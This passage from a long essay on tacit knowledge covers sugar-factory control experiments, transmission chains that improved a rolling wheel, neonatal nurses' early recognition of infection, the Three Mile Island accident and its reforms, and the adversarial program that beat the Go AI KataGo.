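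The students whose target changed were on target in about 4 turns of the first block, on average, and 6.4 of the second, almost as many as the 6.6 for students whose target stayed the same. They fell behind only in the third block, with 6.3 turns against 7.8. They may just have become used to the game, but a list of moves for the first target could not have produced their improvement in the second block.

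The students seem to have learned some remembered cases and rough tendencies. Some also learned what happens at the extremes, where hiring 100 workers always gives the lowest output and hiring 1,200 the highest. This knowledge is causal, but it is shallow in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense because it holds over a narrow range. The result is much weaker than Lipton's example of the machine user might suggest, but the students practised on the simulated factory for an hour or less, compared with a technician's ten years.

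### Asking the wrong questions

Shanks and St. John doubt that the experiments revealed any unconscious knowledge. They argue that a test of awareness must cover the information people are using and be sensitive enough to detect everything relevant that they consciously know.

An experiment from the 1950s shows how researchers can fail the first condition. Psychologists asked people to say whatever words came to mind, and murmured "umhmm" after every plural noun. People began to say more plural nouns but seemed unaware that the murmurs had anything to do with plurals. In 1961 Don Dulany showed that they were following their own theory that the experimenter approved when they stayed on the same subject. Someone who heard a murmur after "emeralds" would go on to "rubies", which is also plural. People knew what rule they were following, but the experimenters had asked them about plurals instead.

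Likewise, someone who has learned to run the factory as a set of separate situations may do badly on questions about the general structure of the task, but might do well if asked what she does when output is at 7,000 tons. The questionnaire may also fail the second condition, since people answer it outside the game, without the cues that normally jog their memories. In a later chapter on controlling complex systems, Berry reports that people did show some knowledge when the test was a continuation of the computer task. She concludes that people who interact with such a system probably gain both tacit and explicit knowledge.

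Shanks and St. John suggest asking each practised participant to instruct a partner. If the partner performs as well as the instructor, the instructor has put everything that matters into words. William Stanley and colleagues had tried something similar in 1989, and found that people's own control improved well before their advice was much use to novices. Dienes and Berry (1997) cite that study and Berry and Broadbent's as evidence that people can learn to control complex systems without being able to freely describe to others how they do it. Advice seems a fairer test than a questionnaire because the person giving it can choose what to mention. The result still depends on how well she explains and how well the novice follows, so a poor result doesn't prove that she has nothing more to say.

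Berry and Broadbent also found that participants who ran the factory better tended to do worse on the questions. Some psychologists inferred that people have two ways of learning, one conscious and one not, which interfere with each other. Buchner and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation. The questions cover the factory's whole range of behaviour. A participant who soon reaches 9,000 tons and stays close to it sees only a small part of that range, while one who swings between 2,000 and 12,000 tons sees far more of it.

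The data from their first experiment fit this fairly well. In the second block, students who were on target more often had encountered fewer different situations (a correlation of −0.40, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation), and students who had encountered more situations answered more questions correctly (0.37). The direct correlation between control and correct answers was only −0.10, which could easily be chance. Berry and Broadbent's evidence on this point was also weak. Only one of their ten correlations was clearly below zero, although the average of all ten was too.

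The second experiment fits less well. The students with changing targets encountered more situations than the others, about 40 compared with 31, but answered fewer questions correctly, about 8 out of 24 compared with 10. Perhaps they saw each situation too rarely to remember it. The basic point still seems sound, and it applies well beyond sugar factories. An operator has little chance to learn how a system goes wrong if it nearly always runs well.

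The best evidence for two separate kinds of learning came from a 1988 study by Hayes and Broadbent, which Shanks and St. John discuss. It used two versions of the simulated person. Participants could describe the rule accurately when the person responded to what they had just done, but described it very poorly when the person responded to what they had done one turn earlier.

Hayes and Broadbent then changed the rules. When participants also had to produce random letters or digits, which keeps conscious attention busy, the change disrupted the easy version more than the delayed one. Without the extra task, it disrupted the delayed version more. We would expect this if an unconscious process had learned the delayed version and could carry on without conscious attention. But Green and Shanks repeated the study in 1993 and found none of these differences. They suggested that Hayes and Broadbent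 had included people who had learned very little before the rules changed.

Better experiments may not end the dispute. Reber (2013) traces its persistence to the fact that researchers define this kind of memory by the absence of something, such as conscious awareness. Since it is impossible to prove a negative, a critic can always say that a more sensitive test would have found some awareness. The critics' case is rather encouraging, though, for anyone who has to rely on an experienced operator. If the critics are right, operators will be able to put some seemingly tacit knowledge into words when they are asked about particular situations, or asked while they are at the controls.

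### The wheel that got faster

A group can get better at running a system by keeping whatever happens to work, though both sides in this dispute assume that people who improve have learned something about the system. In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment that seemed to show groups improving this way.

University students in Lille tried to make a wheel roll as quickly as possible down a sloping track one metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be moved to any of twelve positions, so there were 12⁴ = 20,736 possible arrangements. The students worked in chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and the next in the chain then received that student's last two arrangements and their speeds.

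Two things determine how fast the wheel goes. It spins up more easily when the weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start when its centre of mass, the point around which its weight balances, is high and toward the front. After their five attempts, students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster.

The wheels' average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first students in the chains to about 146 for the fifth, and the fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. The average score on the test stayed at about 4.5 out of 10. In a second set of chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels were no faster. A student who inherited a theory about only one of the two factors tended to explore arrangements that fitted it, and learned less about the other factor.

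If a chain of students can nearly perfect a wheel without understanding it any better, success with a system is weak evidence that anyone involved knows why it behaves as it does. Office workers who share prompts for a language model and keep the ones that work might also get better results without understanding why.

Success in the experiment may still require some causal knowledge, however. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would have earned about 3.3 out of 10, and even the first students scored higher than that. They also tried sensible arrangements more often than chance would predict. They seem to have started with some understanding, which did not grow as the chains improved. Each student also had only five attempts, which left little time to learn.

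A team in Lyon led by François Osiurak suspected that the test was at fault. The team reports in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that one of the three answers was "no difference", which was never correct. Students who assumed that all three answers were equally common might have chosen it a third of the time, and so lost marks however well they understood the wheel. The team built its own wheel, wrote longer tests without that option, and added a control group that never used the wheel. This time understanding improved along with speed.

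Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 participants. Each participant wrote a theory, which went to the next person in the chain if there was one. The researchers marked each theory from 0 to 4 for how well it described the two factors. The theories improved over the first four people in the chains, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. The researchers also used the Lille test of paired wheels, without its "no difference" option. Scores on this test were unrelated to the quality of people's theories or the speed of their wheels.

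Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed because it asked people to compare wheels, although they had practised building them. Shanks and St. John made much the same complaint about the sugar factory, but in the wheel study people's written statements matched their performance better than their answers to "what if" questions did. The link between theories and speed is weaker evidence than it looks, because each person inherited a theory as well as two wheels. Theories and speeds could therefore both have improved along the chain without one causing the other.

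Another reply is that people can succeed without knowing why, but that their success may not last. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that a technique learned by copying may keep working while the situation stays the same. If the original materials run out, or people need an old tool for a new task, they will often have to know why the technique worked in order to adapt it. The wheel experiments didn't test this, because the track and the goal stayed the same throughout each chain. The experimenters could easily have asked the fifth person to make the wheel roll as slowly as possible without stopping, to see whether she knew where to move the weights.

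## Neonatal nurses who see infection before they can say why

Nurses in neonatal intensive care, which treats premature and very sick newborns, can have years to learn their work, far longer than anyone spent running the simulated sugar factory. In 1993, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter published a study of such nurses, who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first describe how they did it, according to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

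The nurses could say much more when the researchers asked about particular babies. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter listed the cues that had led the nurses to correct diagnoses. According to the review *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* (2019), 36% of these cues appeared nowhere in the medical literature or in training materials. The new cues included poor muscle tone, swelling from fluid under the skin, and "sick eyes". A few cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

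### Asking about one baby at a time

The researchers used the critical decision method, an interview technique that Gary Klein and two colleagues described in 1989. In the first interviews, they gave the nurses no guidance about what sort of detail to provide, as Feldon (2007) clarified in an *Erratum* to an earlier article. They asked more pointed questions about specific incidents afterwards.

Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the same method to find out how nurses recognise a different danger, a disease in which part of the bowel becomes infected and dies. Each interview took up to two hours and had four steps:

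1. The nurse recalled a baby she had rightly suspected of having the disease.
2. She and the interviewer put the events in order on a timeline.
3. The interviewer went back along the timeline and asked what she had thought, suspected and judged at each point.
4. She recalled a baby she had wrongly suspected of having the disease, and one in whom she had missed it or taken it for something else.

The third step probably brings out the most information. A nurse who cannot say how she recognises the disease in general may still remember that a baby's belly measured a centimetre more at four in the morning than at midnight.

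Militello then divided the stories at the 117 points where a nurse's view of the baby had changed, and noted which cues were present and how worried the nurse was at each point. Nearly all the early signs, such as a slightly swollen belly, have a harmless explanation when they occur alone. After one or two of them, an experienced nurse begins to suspect the disease and looks for more. If two or more occur together with signs of infection, such as a change in the baby's colour, she will usually tell a doctor or the nurse in charge. A late sign, such as a hard or discoloured belly, means the baby needs a doctor immediately.

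Nursing textbooks often listed the same signs without separating the early ones from the late ones. The nurses knew which combinations mattered and what to expect next, and they judged each sign against what was normal for that baby. This may be why the nurses in the infection study said so little when asked a general question about how they knew, since there is no short answer if no single sign gives the illness away.

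One of Militello's results counts against the view that such knowledge takes long familiarity. Fourteen of the nurses had worked in neonatal intensive care for an average of ten years and the other five for an average of two, yet the two groups assessed babies in much the same way. Militello suggests that two years may be long enough to learn. But five nurses is a small group, and once everyone knows the diagnosis, almost any nurse might be able to give a plausible account of the signs, whatever she noticed at the time.

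### How much the nurses knew

The infection study gives good reason to think the nurses' knowledge was real. They suspected infection before tests confirmed it, and they used cues that their textbooks did not contain. Kahneman and Klein add that Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and then created a programme to teach the early signs to new nurses.

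The nurses' accuracy is harder to judge, because remembered cases don't show how many healthy babies looked just as worrying. Testing a cue such as "sick eyes" would require recording how every baby's eyes looked before anyone knew which babies were infected. A nurse might also name a cue that did not affect her judgement. Kahneman and Klein warn that researchers cannot expect people to explain their decisions accurately, and they treat these interviews as evidence for inferring the real cues.

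Lipton's machine user learns causes by changing things and seeing what happens, whereas a nurse looking at a limp baby has to work back from an effect to its cause. She might have learned only that babies who look like this soon get worse, which would be enough to raise the alarm but would not tell her why the baby was limp. Militello's nurses seem to have known somewhat more, because they treated scattered signs as effects of one developing disease and knew which other signs to look for if they were right. I would call that a modest form of understanding why.

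The nurses could also put much of what they knew into words once someone asked the right questions. This fits what critics of the sugar factory experiments suspected, that people can say more about particular situations than about a task in general. But even good questions may leave a lot unsaid. Swaby, Shu and colleagues (2022), who reviewed 80 clinical studies in *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, note that experts describing a task may leave out up to 70% of the steps and decisions it requires. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a comparison in which surgeons who taught with the help of such interview methods described only 22% more steps on average than they did unprompted.

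### Two conditions for trusting a hunch

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how often intuitive judgements go wrong, while Klein spent much of his studying people whose intuitions served them well, such as firefighting commanders. The two men expected to disagree about expert intuition but found that they mostly agreed. Both accept the view of the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon that intuition is simply recognition. On this view, a nurse sees that a baby is ill much as anyone sees that a friend looks tired.

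Kahneman and Klein conclude that people develop reliable intuitions only if their environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and they get enough practice and good feedback to learn those cues. A burning building very probably gives some sign before it collapses, so a commander who has seen many fires can learn to notice it. Public information is unlikely to contain a similar sign that a particular share is about to rise, because the price would already reflect it.

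Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which spread the infection. Many of them did fall ill, and each new case must have made him more confident in his intuition.

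Feeling certain does not make a judgement reliable when these conditions are missing. In the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but the feeling persisted. He and Klein explain that people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, even if the information is poor, and that a wrong hunch feels the same as a right one. A hospital therefore has to judge a nurse's calibration, the match between how confident she is and how often she is right, from a record of her predictions and what happened, not from how sure she sounds.

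Neonatal nurses meet both conditions fairly well. Infection very probably has early effects on a baby's body, and a nurse who works in intensive care for years sees many sick babies and many test results. But her feedback has gaps. If a doctor gives a baby antibiotics because she is worried, and the baby does well, she may never be certain that there was an infection. If a baby she thought healthy falls ill two days later, she may be at home. Both gaps would tend to make her overestimate her accuracy.

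A nurse can meet the conditions for expert judgement on one task without being an expert on others. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed professions in which experience seemed to produce expertise and professions in which it did not, and nurses appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions. A nurse who is excellent at spotting infection may be no better than anyone else at predicting which parents will cope once the baby goes home.

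### Worry as a reason to call for help

Many hospitals have an emergency team that ward staff can call to the bedside when a patient seems to be getting worse. They usually call because of abnormal vital signs, such as a racing pulse or low blood pressure. But *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* reports that hospitals increasingly accept a nurse's worry as a reason to call on its own, or count it towards a warning score.

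They have a practical reason to do so, because vital signs can look reassuring when the patient is in danger. The commentary *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* gives the example of a heart attack patient who scores below 5 on the National Early Warning Score, a British scale built on vital signs, but has other symptoms that require emergency care. It also describes a Dutch score designed to spell out nurses' worry through nine indicators. Most are fairly specific, such as breathing, pain and shivering, but one covers the nurse's subjective observations, which leaves room for concerns the nurse cannot specify.

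The systematic review *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* found that nurses often describe being worried before the vital signs change. But all the evidence was retrospective, which the review warns might have biased the results. Nurses who know that a patient collapsed may remember more worry than they felt.

Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, avoided this problem by recording nurses' worry before the outcome was known. Nurses in four adult hospital units rated their worry about each patient on a five-point scale at the start of the shift, and again whenever it changed. Across 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift), worry predicted deterioration within 24 hours.

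The study recorded only 169 serious events, about one for every 184 patient-shifts. When events are this rare, even a good predictor gives many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that nurses were worried before 80% of the events and in only 5% of the other shifts. They would have been right about 135 times and wrong about 1,550 times, so only about one worry in twelve would have come before an event. Even so, a patient whose nurse was worried would have been about 15 times as likely to deteriorate as the average patient.

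Whether such a signal is good enough depends on what people do with it. A call brings a team to examine the patient, and the team can look for its own reasons before treating anyone. A false alarm takes up some of the team's time, while a missed emergency may kill the patient. Unexplained worry can therefore be a good reason to examine a patient even if it would be a poor reason to operate. Stopping an AI system on such grounds, though, could be far more disruptive than a bedside visit.

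### A program that reads nurses' record-keeping

A nurse can also reveal her worry without saying so. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* explains that nurses who are concerned about a patient change how they monitor that patient. For example, a nurse might take a blood pressure reading at three in the morning when the next was not due until six.

A machine learning program called CONCERN looks for such changes. It uses the frequency and timing of nurses' assessments, among other things, to produce a new risk score every hour, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. Staff see the result as green, yellow or red, Peter Liu writes in a summary for JournalFeed.

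Rossetti and colleagues tested the CONCERN program in a year-long randomised trial across 74 clinical units in two health systems (*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, *Nature Medicine*, 2025). They randomly assigned whole units to use CONCERN or continue their usual care. About half of the 60,893 hospital stays were in units that used the program. Patients in those units had a 35.6% lower risk of death, a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) and 11.2% shorter stays, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*.

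The first figure, 35.6%, is a relative reduction in the risk of dying at any given moment among patients still in hospital. If 20 patients in every thousand would otherwise have died, a reduction of about that size over the whole stay would save about seven of them. That would be a very large benefit for a program that works from records nurses keep anyway.

Random assignment makes this trial much stronger evidence than nurses' memories of past cases, but it tested the program as a whole. Staff could see the coloured display and knew which units had the program, and the extra attention it drew to patients may have helped regardless of what the score was based on. Nurses also check patients more often for reasons they could easily state, such as a fever or a doctor's order. We therefore can't tell from the trial how much of the benefit came from hunches the nurses could not have explained.

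A program might make better use of people's judgements than they do themselves. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, probably because people judge the same case differently on different days, while a model is consistent. CONCERN can likewise apply one rule to every patient at every hour, although it is not a copy of any nurse's judgement.

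That consistency helps only while the records keep the same meaning. If a hospital ordered hourly checks for everyone, or nurses began making extra entries to turn the display red, the program would face a distribution shift. An extra blood pressure reading at three in the morning might no longer mean that anyone was worried.

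## Three Mile Island and the engineer added to the shift

Neonatal nurses see many sick babies, but the operators of a nuclear plant may work for years without seeing a serious accident, so nearly all their practice comes from running the plant when it works. On 28 March 1979, the operators at Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania, judged how much cooling water the reactor held by the level in one tank, a rule that had worked well in normal conditions. When a valve stuck open and water began to escape, the level in that tank rose, so they cut back the emergency water supply. The core overheated and suffered severe damage.

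The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, investigated for six months. It found that poor training helped turn a minor fault into a serious accident, but it also blamed the plant's designers, its managers and the regulator.

Two seemingly opposed reforms followed. One put a person with engineering training on every shift. The other changed the emergency procedures so that operators could respond without first working out what had gone wrong.

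### What the water level normally showed

In a reactor of this type, the water that cools the core has to stay liquid at temperatures far above its usual boiling point, so the plant keeps it at about 2,155 pounds per square inch, nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure. A large tank called the pressurizer maintains this pressure. At Three Mile Island, the tank normally held 800 cubic feet of water with 700 cubic feet of steam above it, and operators could raise or lower the pressure by heating or cooling the water.

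The rest of the cooling system normally contains no steam, which is why the level in the tank is so informative. The relation is simple:

L = W − C + S

where L is the volume of water in the pressurizer, W the volume of water in the whole system, C the capacity of the system outside the pressurizer, and S the volume of any steam outside the pressurizer. C never changes, and S is normally zero. So if the level rises, the volume of water in the system must have risen by the same amount.

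Operators also had a good reason to stop the level from rising too far. If water filled the pressurizer, there would be no cushion of steam, and the pressure would become hard to control. Operators called this "going solid", and their training taught them to avoid it because it might damage the system.

The rule fails once water starts to boil outside the pressurizer. Suppose 500 cubic feet of water escapes while 700 cubic feet of steam forms in the reactor. The water in the pressurizer then rises from 800 to 1,000 cubic feet (800 − 500 + 700), even though the system has lost water. Similarly, when someone loosens the cap on a shaken bottle of lemonade, the pressure drops, bubbles form, and the liquid climbs the neck without any being added.

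### Two hours with an open valve

Shortly after four in the morning, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The steam generators then removed less heat from the reactor's own water, which grew hotter and expanded, and the pressure rose. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to release the pressure, as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and shut down the nuclear reaction. The core still needed cooling, because the radioactive material in it kept producing about 6% as much heat as before.

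The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open. After two minutes the falling pressure set off the emergency injection pumps, which began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The water level in the pressurizer was already rising, partly because another pump had been adding water faster than it escaped through the valve, and partly because the water was heating up and expanding.

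Edward Frederick, one of the two operators in the control room, took the rising level to mean that "we were soon going to have a solid system". About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, he turned one off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

About a minute later, the pressure was so low that the water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed more water into the pressurizer, raising its level again. The operators then started to drain water from the system as well. Over the first 100 minutes, the system lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity. At full flow, the emergency pumps could easily have replaced this average loss of 320 gallons a minute, but they could not at the rate Frederick had set.

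Frederick could explain exactly why he had cut the flow, unlike Lipton's expert machine user, whose knowledge is sound but hard to put into words. His reason would have been a good one in normal conditions.

The falling pressure should have made the crew suspicious, since a system with too much water would not normally lose pressure. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and saw that the level was very high while the pressure was low. He had never seen this before. "They have always performed consistently," he told the Kemeny Commission. The operators had never met the combination either, at the plant or in training, and the simulator they had trained on could not produce it.

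Other signs of the leak appeared over the next hour:

| Time | Sign | Cause | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:11 | An alarm showed high water in a sump under the reactor building | Water from the open valve had overflowed a tank | Turned off the sump pumps about half an hour later, without knowing where the water came from |
| 4:20 | Instruments counted more neutrons than normal in the core | Steam was displacing water around the fuel | Did not recognise the cause |
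| Soon after 5:00 | The four main cooling pumps shook violently | They were pumping steam as well as water | Turned off two pumps at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41, to protect them from damage |

The operators had been trained to turn off shaking pumps, just as they had been trained to keep the pressurizer from filling up. Turning off the pumps stopped the forced flow of water through the core.

The operators' familiarity with the plant made them miss another sign that the relief valve was open. A pipe led from the valve to a drain tank, and one emergency procedure gave a pipe temperature of 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But the valve, or another one near it, had been leaking slightly for some time, so the operators were used to high readings. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, had seen readings of about 198°F in the logs and could remember some just over 200°F. During the accident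 the pipe reached 285°F. Zewe thought the high readings came from heat left over from when the valve had opened. A newcomer who compared the reading with the procedure might have been more worried.

The crew finally closed a backup valve at 6:22, which stopped the leak. Shortly before, Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had asked on a conference call whether that valve was shut. It is unclear whether his question prompted the crew to close it. Frederick testified that a supervisor from the next shift had suggested closing it, but also that the crew could think of nothing else to try.

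Nobody restored the emergency flow for almost another hour. By 6:48, as much as two thirds of the core may have been above the water. The metal casing failed on about 90% of the fuel rods, but almost all the radioactive iodine that escaped from the fuel stayed inside the plant.

### A misleading light and a hundred alarms

The operators had a reasonable excuse for not suspecting the relief valve, because a light on the control panel seemed to show that it had closed. The light actually showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The company had added the light after an earlier failure at the same reactor. In March 1978 the valve had opened when it lost power, and the operators did not notice because they had no indicator of its position, according to *Safety Injection Occurs at TMI-2*, a record kept by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

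More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, the other operator, said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel. Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind. The Kemeny Commission found that the firm that designed the control room had never systematically checked how well it would work in a serious accident. An operator had complained about the room in 1978, but the company changed nothing.

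Trainees at Three Mile Island scored above the national average in the NRC's licensing examinations, so the operators' formal qualifications were not the problem. But the NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid little attention to small leaks, although a major government study in 1974 had found that small leaks were much more likely and could be just as serious. The Commission concluded from that study's figures that the industry had already run reactors for long enough to expect an accident like this one.

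### The warning from Davis-Besse

Some engineers had understood the danger more than a year earlier. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The water reached boiling point within six minutes and the pressurizer level rose to its maximum, according to the NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*. The operators also interfered with the emergency injection, apparently because they relied on the rising level. After 20 to 25 minutes they realised the valve was open and closed the backup valve. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that night, later defended his counterparts in Pennsylvania in the essay *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

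Derivan's crew had more room for error because their reactor was running at only 9% of full power. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly, perhaps probably, have uncovered the core. An NRC official also foresaw that operators might make this mistake, and an engineer at another power company analysed how the level could rise while the pressure fell. None of these warnings led to new instructions for operators. An NRC notice listed the Davis-Besse event under "valve malfunctions", a heading unlikely to alert readers to what the operators had done.

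So some people in the industry understood this part of the mechanism, and others knew how to run the plant from day to day. A company can reasonably divide the work this way, but only if the first group can tell the second when a familiar rule is about to fail. At Three Mile Island, one clear paragraph about the pressurizer might have helped the operators more than a general course in reactor physics.

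### An adviser who may not touch the controls

The NRC responded by putting some of this knowledge in the control room. In October 1979 it ordered every plant to have a shift technical advisor on duty by the start of 1980. Doane (2021) sets out the requirements in *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design*. The advisor needed a degree in science or engineering, or the equivalent, and specific training in how the plant behaves in abnormal conditions. The advisor would help the shift supervisor work out what was happening and what to do about it, but would have no duty to operate the controls or command the crew.

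Keeping the advisor away from the controls makes sense because Frederick and Faust had to deal with a stream of alarms while they tried to work out the cause. A person with nothing to operate has more time to notice that two readings conflict. The order also implies that the operators do not all need to understand the mechanism in depth, as long as somebody nearby does and the supervisor listens.

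Having someone with technical knowledge in the room does not guarantee that the crew will understand an accident, however. Kunder noticed the strange combination of high level and low pressure, but the valve stayed open for another hour and a half. The plant's engineers and managers also struggled to understand the accident after they took charge. Rogers, by contrast, asked about the right valve over the telephone. This is only one accident, but it suggests that an advisor needs to know the particular ways people can misread this kind of plant. The NRC's requirement for specific training was probably at least as important as the degree.

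### Procedures that do not need a diagnosis

Before the accident, operators had to diagnose an emergency, such as a leak or a loss of power, and then follow the procedure for that event. Lochbaum (2016) adds in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* that even a correct diagnosis did not help much if the equipment named in the procedure was broken. The crew at Three Mile Island had a procedure for a loss of cooling water, but they did not think it applied because they believed they had too much water.

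The new procedures start from symptoms. Operators watch a few critical safety functions, such as whether the core is getting enough cooling, and act to restore any that are failing. According to a document from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, this lets them respond from the beginning without spending time on a diagnosis or relying on memorised responses. Under such a procedure, operators might have to keep the emergency pumps on whenever the pressure was too low to stop the water from boiling, whatever the level in the pressurizer. Frederick could have followed that instruction without suspecting a problem with the valve.

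Like the old rule about the pressurizer, this reform links actions to readings and lets operators act without a diagnosis. The similarity casts doubt on the reform's apparent implication that functional understanding is enough, and that operators need to know which actions go with which readings but not why.

The new rule uses a better symptom because water boils at a particular temperature at any given pressure, whether a valve has stuck, a pipe has broken or a pump has stopped. The pressurizer level indicates the amount of water only while there is no steam elsewhere in the system. In Hitchcock and Woodward's terms, the generalisation about boiling is deeper because it holds under a wider range of changes. An operator can use the rule without knowing any of this, but whoever chooses it for the procedure has to know how the reactor works.

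Under the reform, engineers therefore use their knowledge of the mechanism earlier, when they write the procedures and have time to check each other's work, so a tired crew does not have to use it at four in the morning. This seems to me a real improvement, but it protects the crew only against accidents the engineers foresaw. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical report on the new approach, concluded that it could work well in theory but raised the concern that very different accidents can have similar symptoms, so operators who look only at the symptoms might respond in a way that does not work. The report proposed going through possible accidents systematically beforehand, which again requires people who know the mechanism.

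### Forty years of advisors

The NRC meant the advisor to be temporary. It said in 1980 that plants might no longer need one once operators had better qualifications and control rooms had better displays. Both improved over the following years, but the advisor stayed. In 1985 the NRC allowed a senior operator to also serve as the advisor, and said it preferred this arrangement. In 1989 it called the advisor a "worthwhile addition" that provided an independent assessment of accidents. Its staff reported in 1993 that crews had become much better at diagnosing and responding to events but still needed an advisor.

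The combined role is attractive because the same person knows how the plant behaves and has studied why. But it may weaken the independence that the NRC valued, because a senior operator who has just made a decision is not the best person to question it.

The two reforms also worked together. Doane, then the NRC's executive director for operations, describes monitoring the critical safety functions as a significant part of the advisor's job in an emergency. The advisor usually has to combine several readings to judge each function. So even when the procedures don't require a diagnosis, someone with engineering training may be interpreting the symptoms.

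It is hard to say how much difference advisors have made. Doane reports that they have been valuable for over 40 years, but this is the regulator's judgement, not a measured effect on accidents. Every operating reactor in the United States had an advisor on shift in 2021, so there were no American plants without one for comparison. Training, displays and procedures also changed at about the time advisors were introduced, and any of these changes could explain better performance.

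The best evidence on whether a crew can do without an advisor comes from NuScale, a company that designs small reactors. It proposed to run up to 12 of them from one control room with three operators and no advisor. The company tested crews of three in demanding simulations, and NRC staff reviewed the results and watched recordings. The crews understood what was happening and completed the tasks an advisor would have done. The staff agreed that the position was unnecessary for this design.

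The result is weak evidence about older plants, because NuScale's displays monitor the safety functions automatically and its reactors can stay safe for at least 72 hours without operator action in the accidents that the safety analysis covers. A simulated test also includes only situations that somebody has thought of. The staff answered that if something happened that neither training nor procedures covered, the crew would have time to call engineers who were not on shift.

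The NRC has since included a similar arrangement in its rules for new kinds of reactor, which it finalised in March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). A company that uses these rules must describe how engineering expertise will be available to operators in all conditions, in case they meet a situation "not covered by procedures or training" (eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations). An earlier draft of the NRC's guidance described this expertise as a substitute for a dedicated advisor.

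An engineer on call can help only if the operators realise that they need help and describe the problem well enough. Kunder was on call on the night of the accident at Three Mile Island. He was told that the turbine and reactor had shut down, and he did not expect what he found when he arrived.

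## Go players and the weakness found in KataGo

Long experience with a system may not reveal a serious flaw in it. For example, by late 2022, strong players of the board game Go had been studying with a program called KataGo for three years. Researchers then trained a second program that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games by exploiting a mistake that even a novice can learn to avoid.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to control more of the board. KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then searches possible continuations before it plays. It also predicts the score and who will end up with each point on the board, so people can use it to find where a game went wrong. KataGo is far stronger than any human, and many professionals and amateurs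 practise against it or use it to review their games. Someone who reviews one 200-move game a week sees its evaluation of more than 10,000 positions a year.

It is less clear how much players learn from this. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023) argued that people play better now that they can study with such programs. TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive player who regularly practises with AI, disagrees in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025) and thinks the paper's own data suggest a minimal effect.

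### A weak player that beats KataGo

A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. These points are called the group's liberties, and a group with plenty of them is usually in no immediate danger.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo by playing a fixed copy of it repeatedly. The adversary could run KataGo's network to predict replies but could not see the network's weights. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game under the scoring rules used for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo did little or no searching. The researchers blocked the trick with a simple rule and trained a new adversary.

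The second adversary exploits a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's own groups, then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the ring's liberties. A human would see the danger and defend the ring, but KataGo often plays elsewhere. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

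This adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans. KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games when it searched 10 million positions per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer. Yet the adversary plays Go poorly. Tony Wang, a novice on the team, beat it convincingly, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website.

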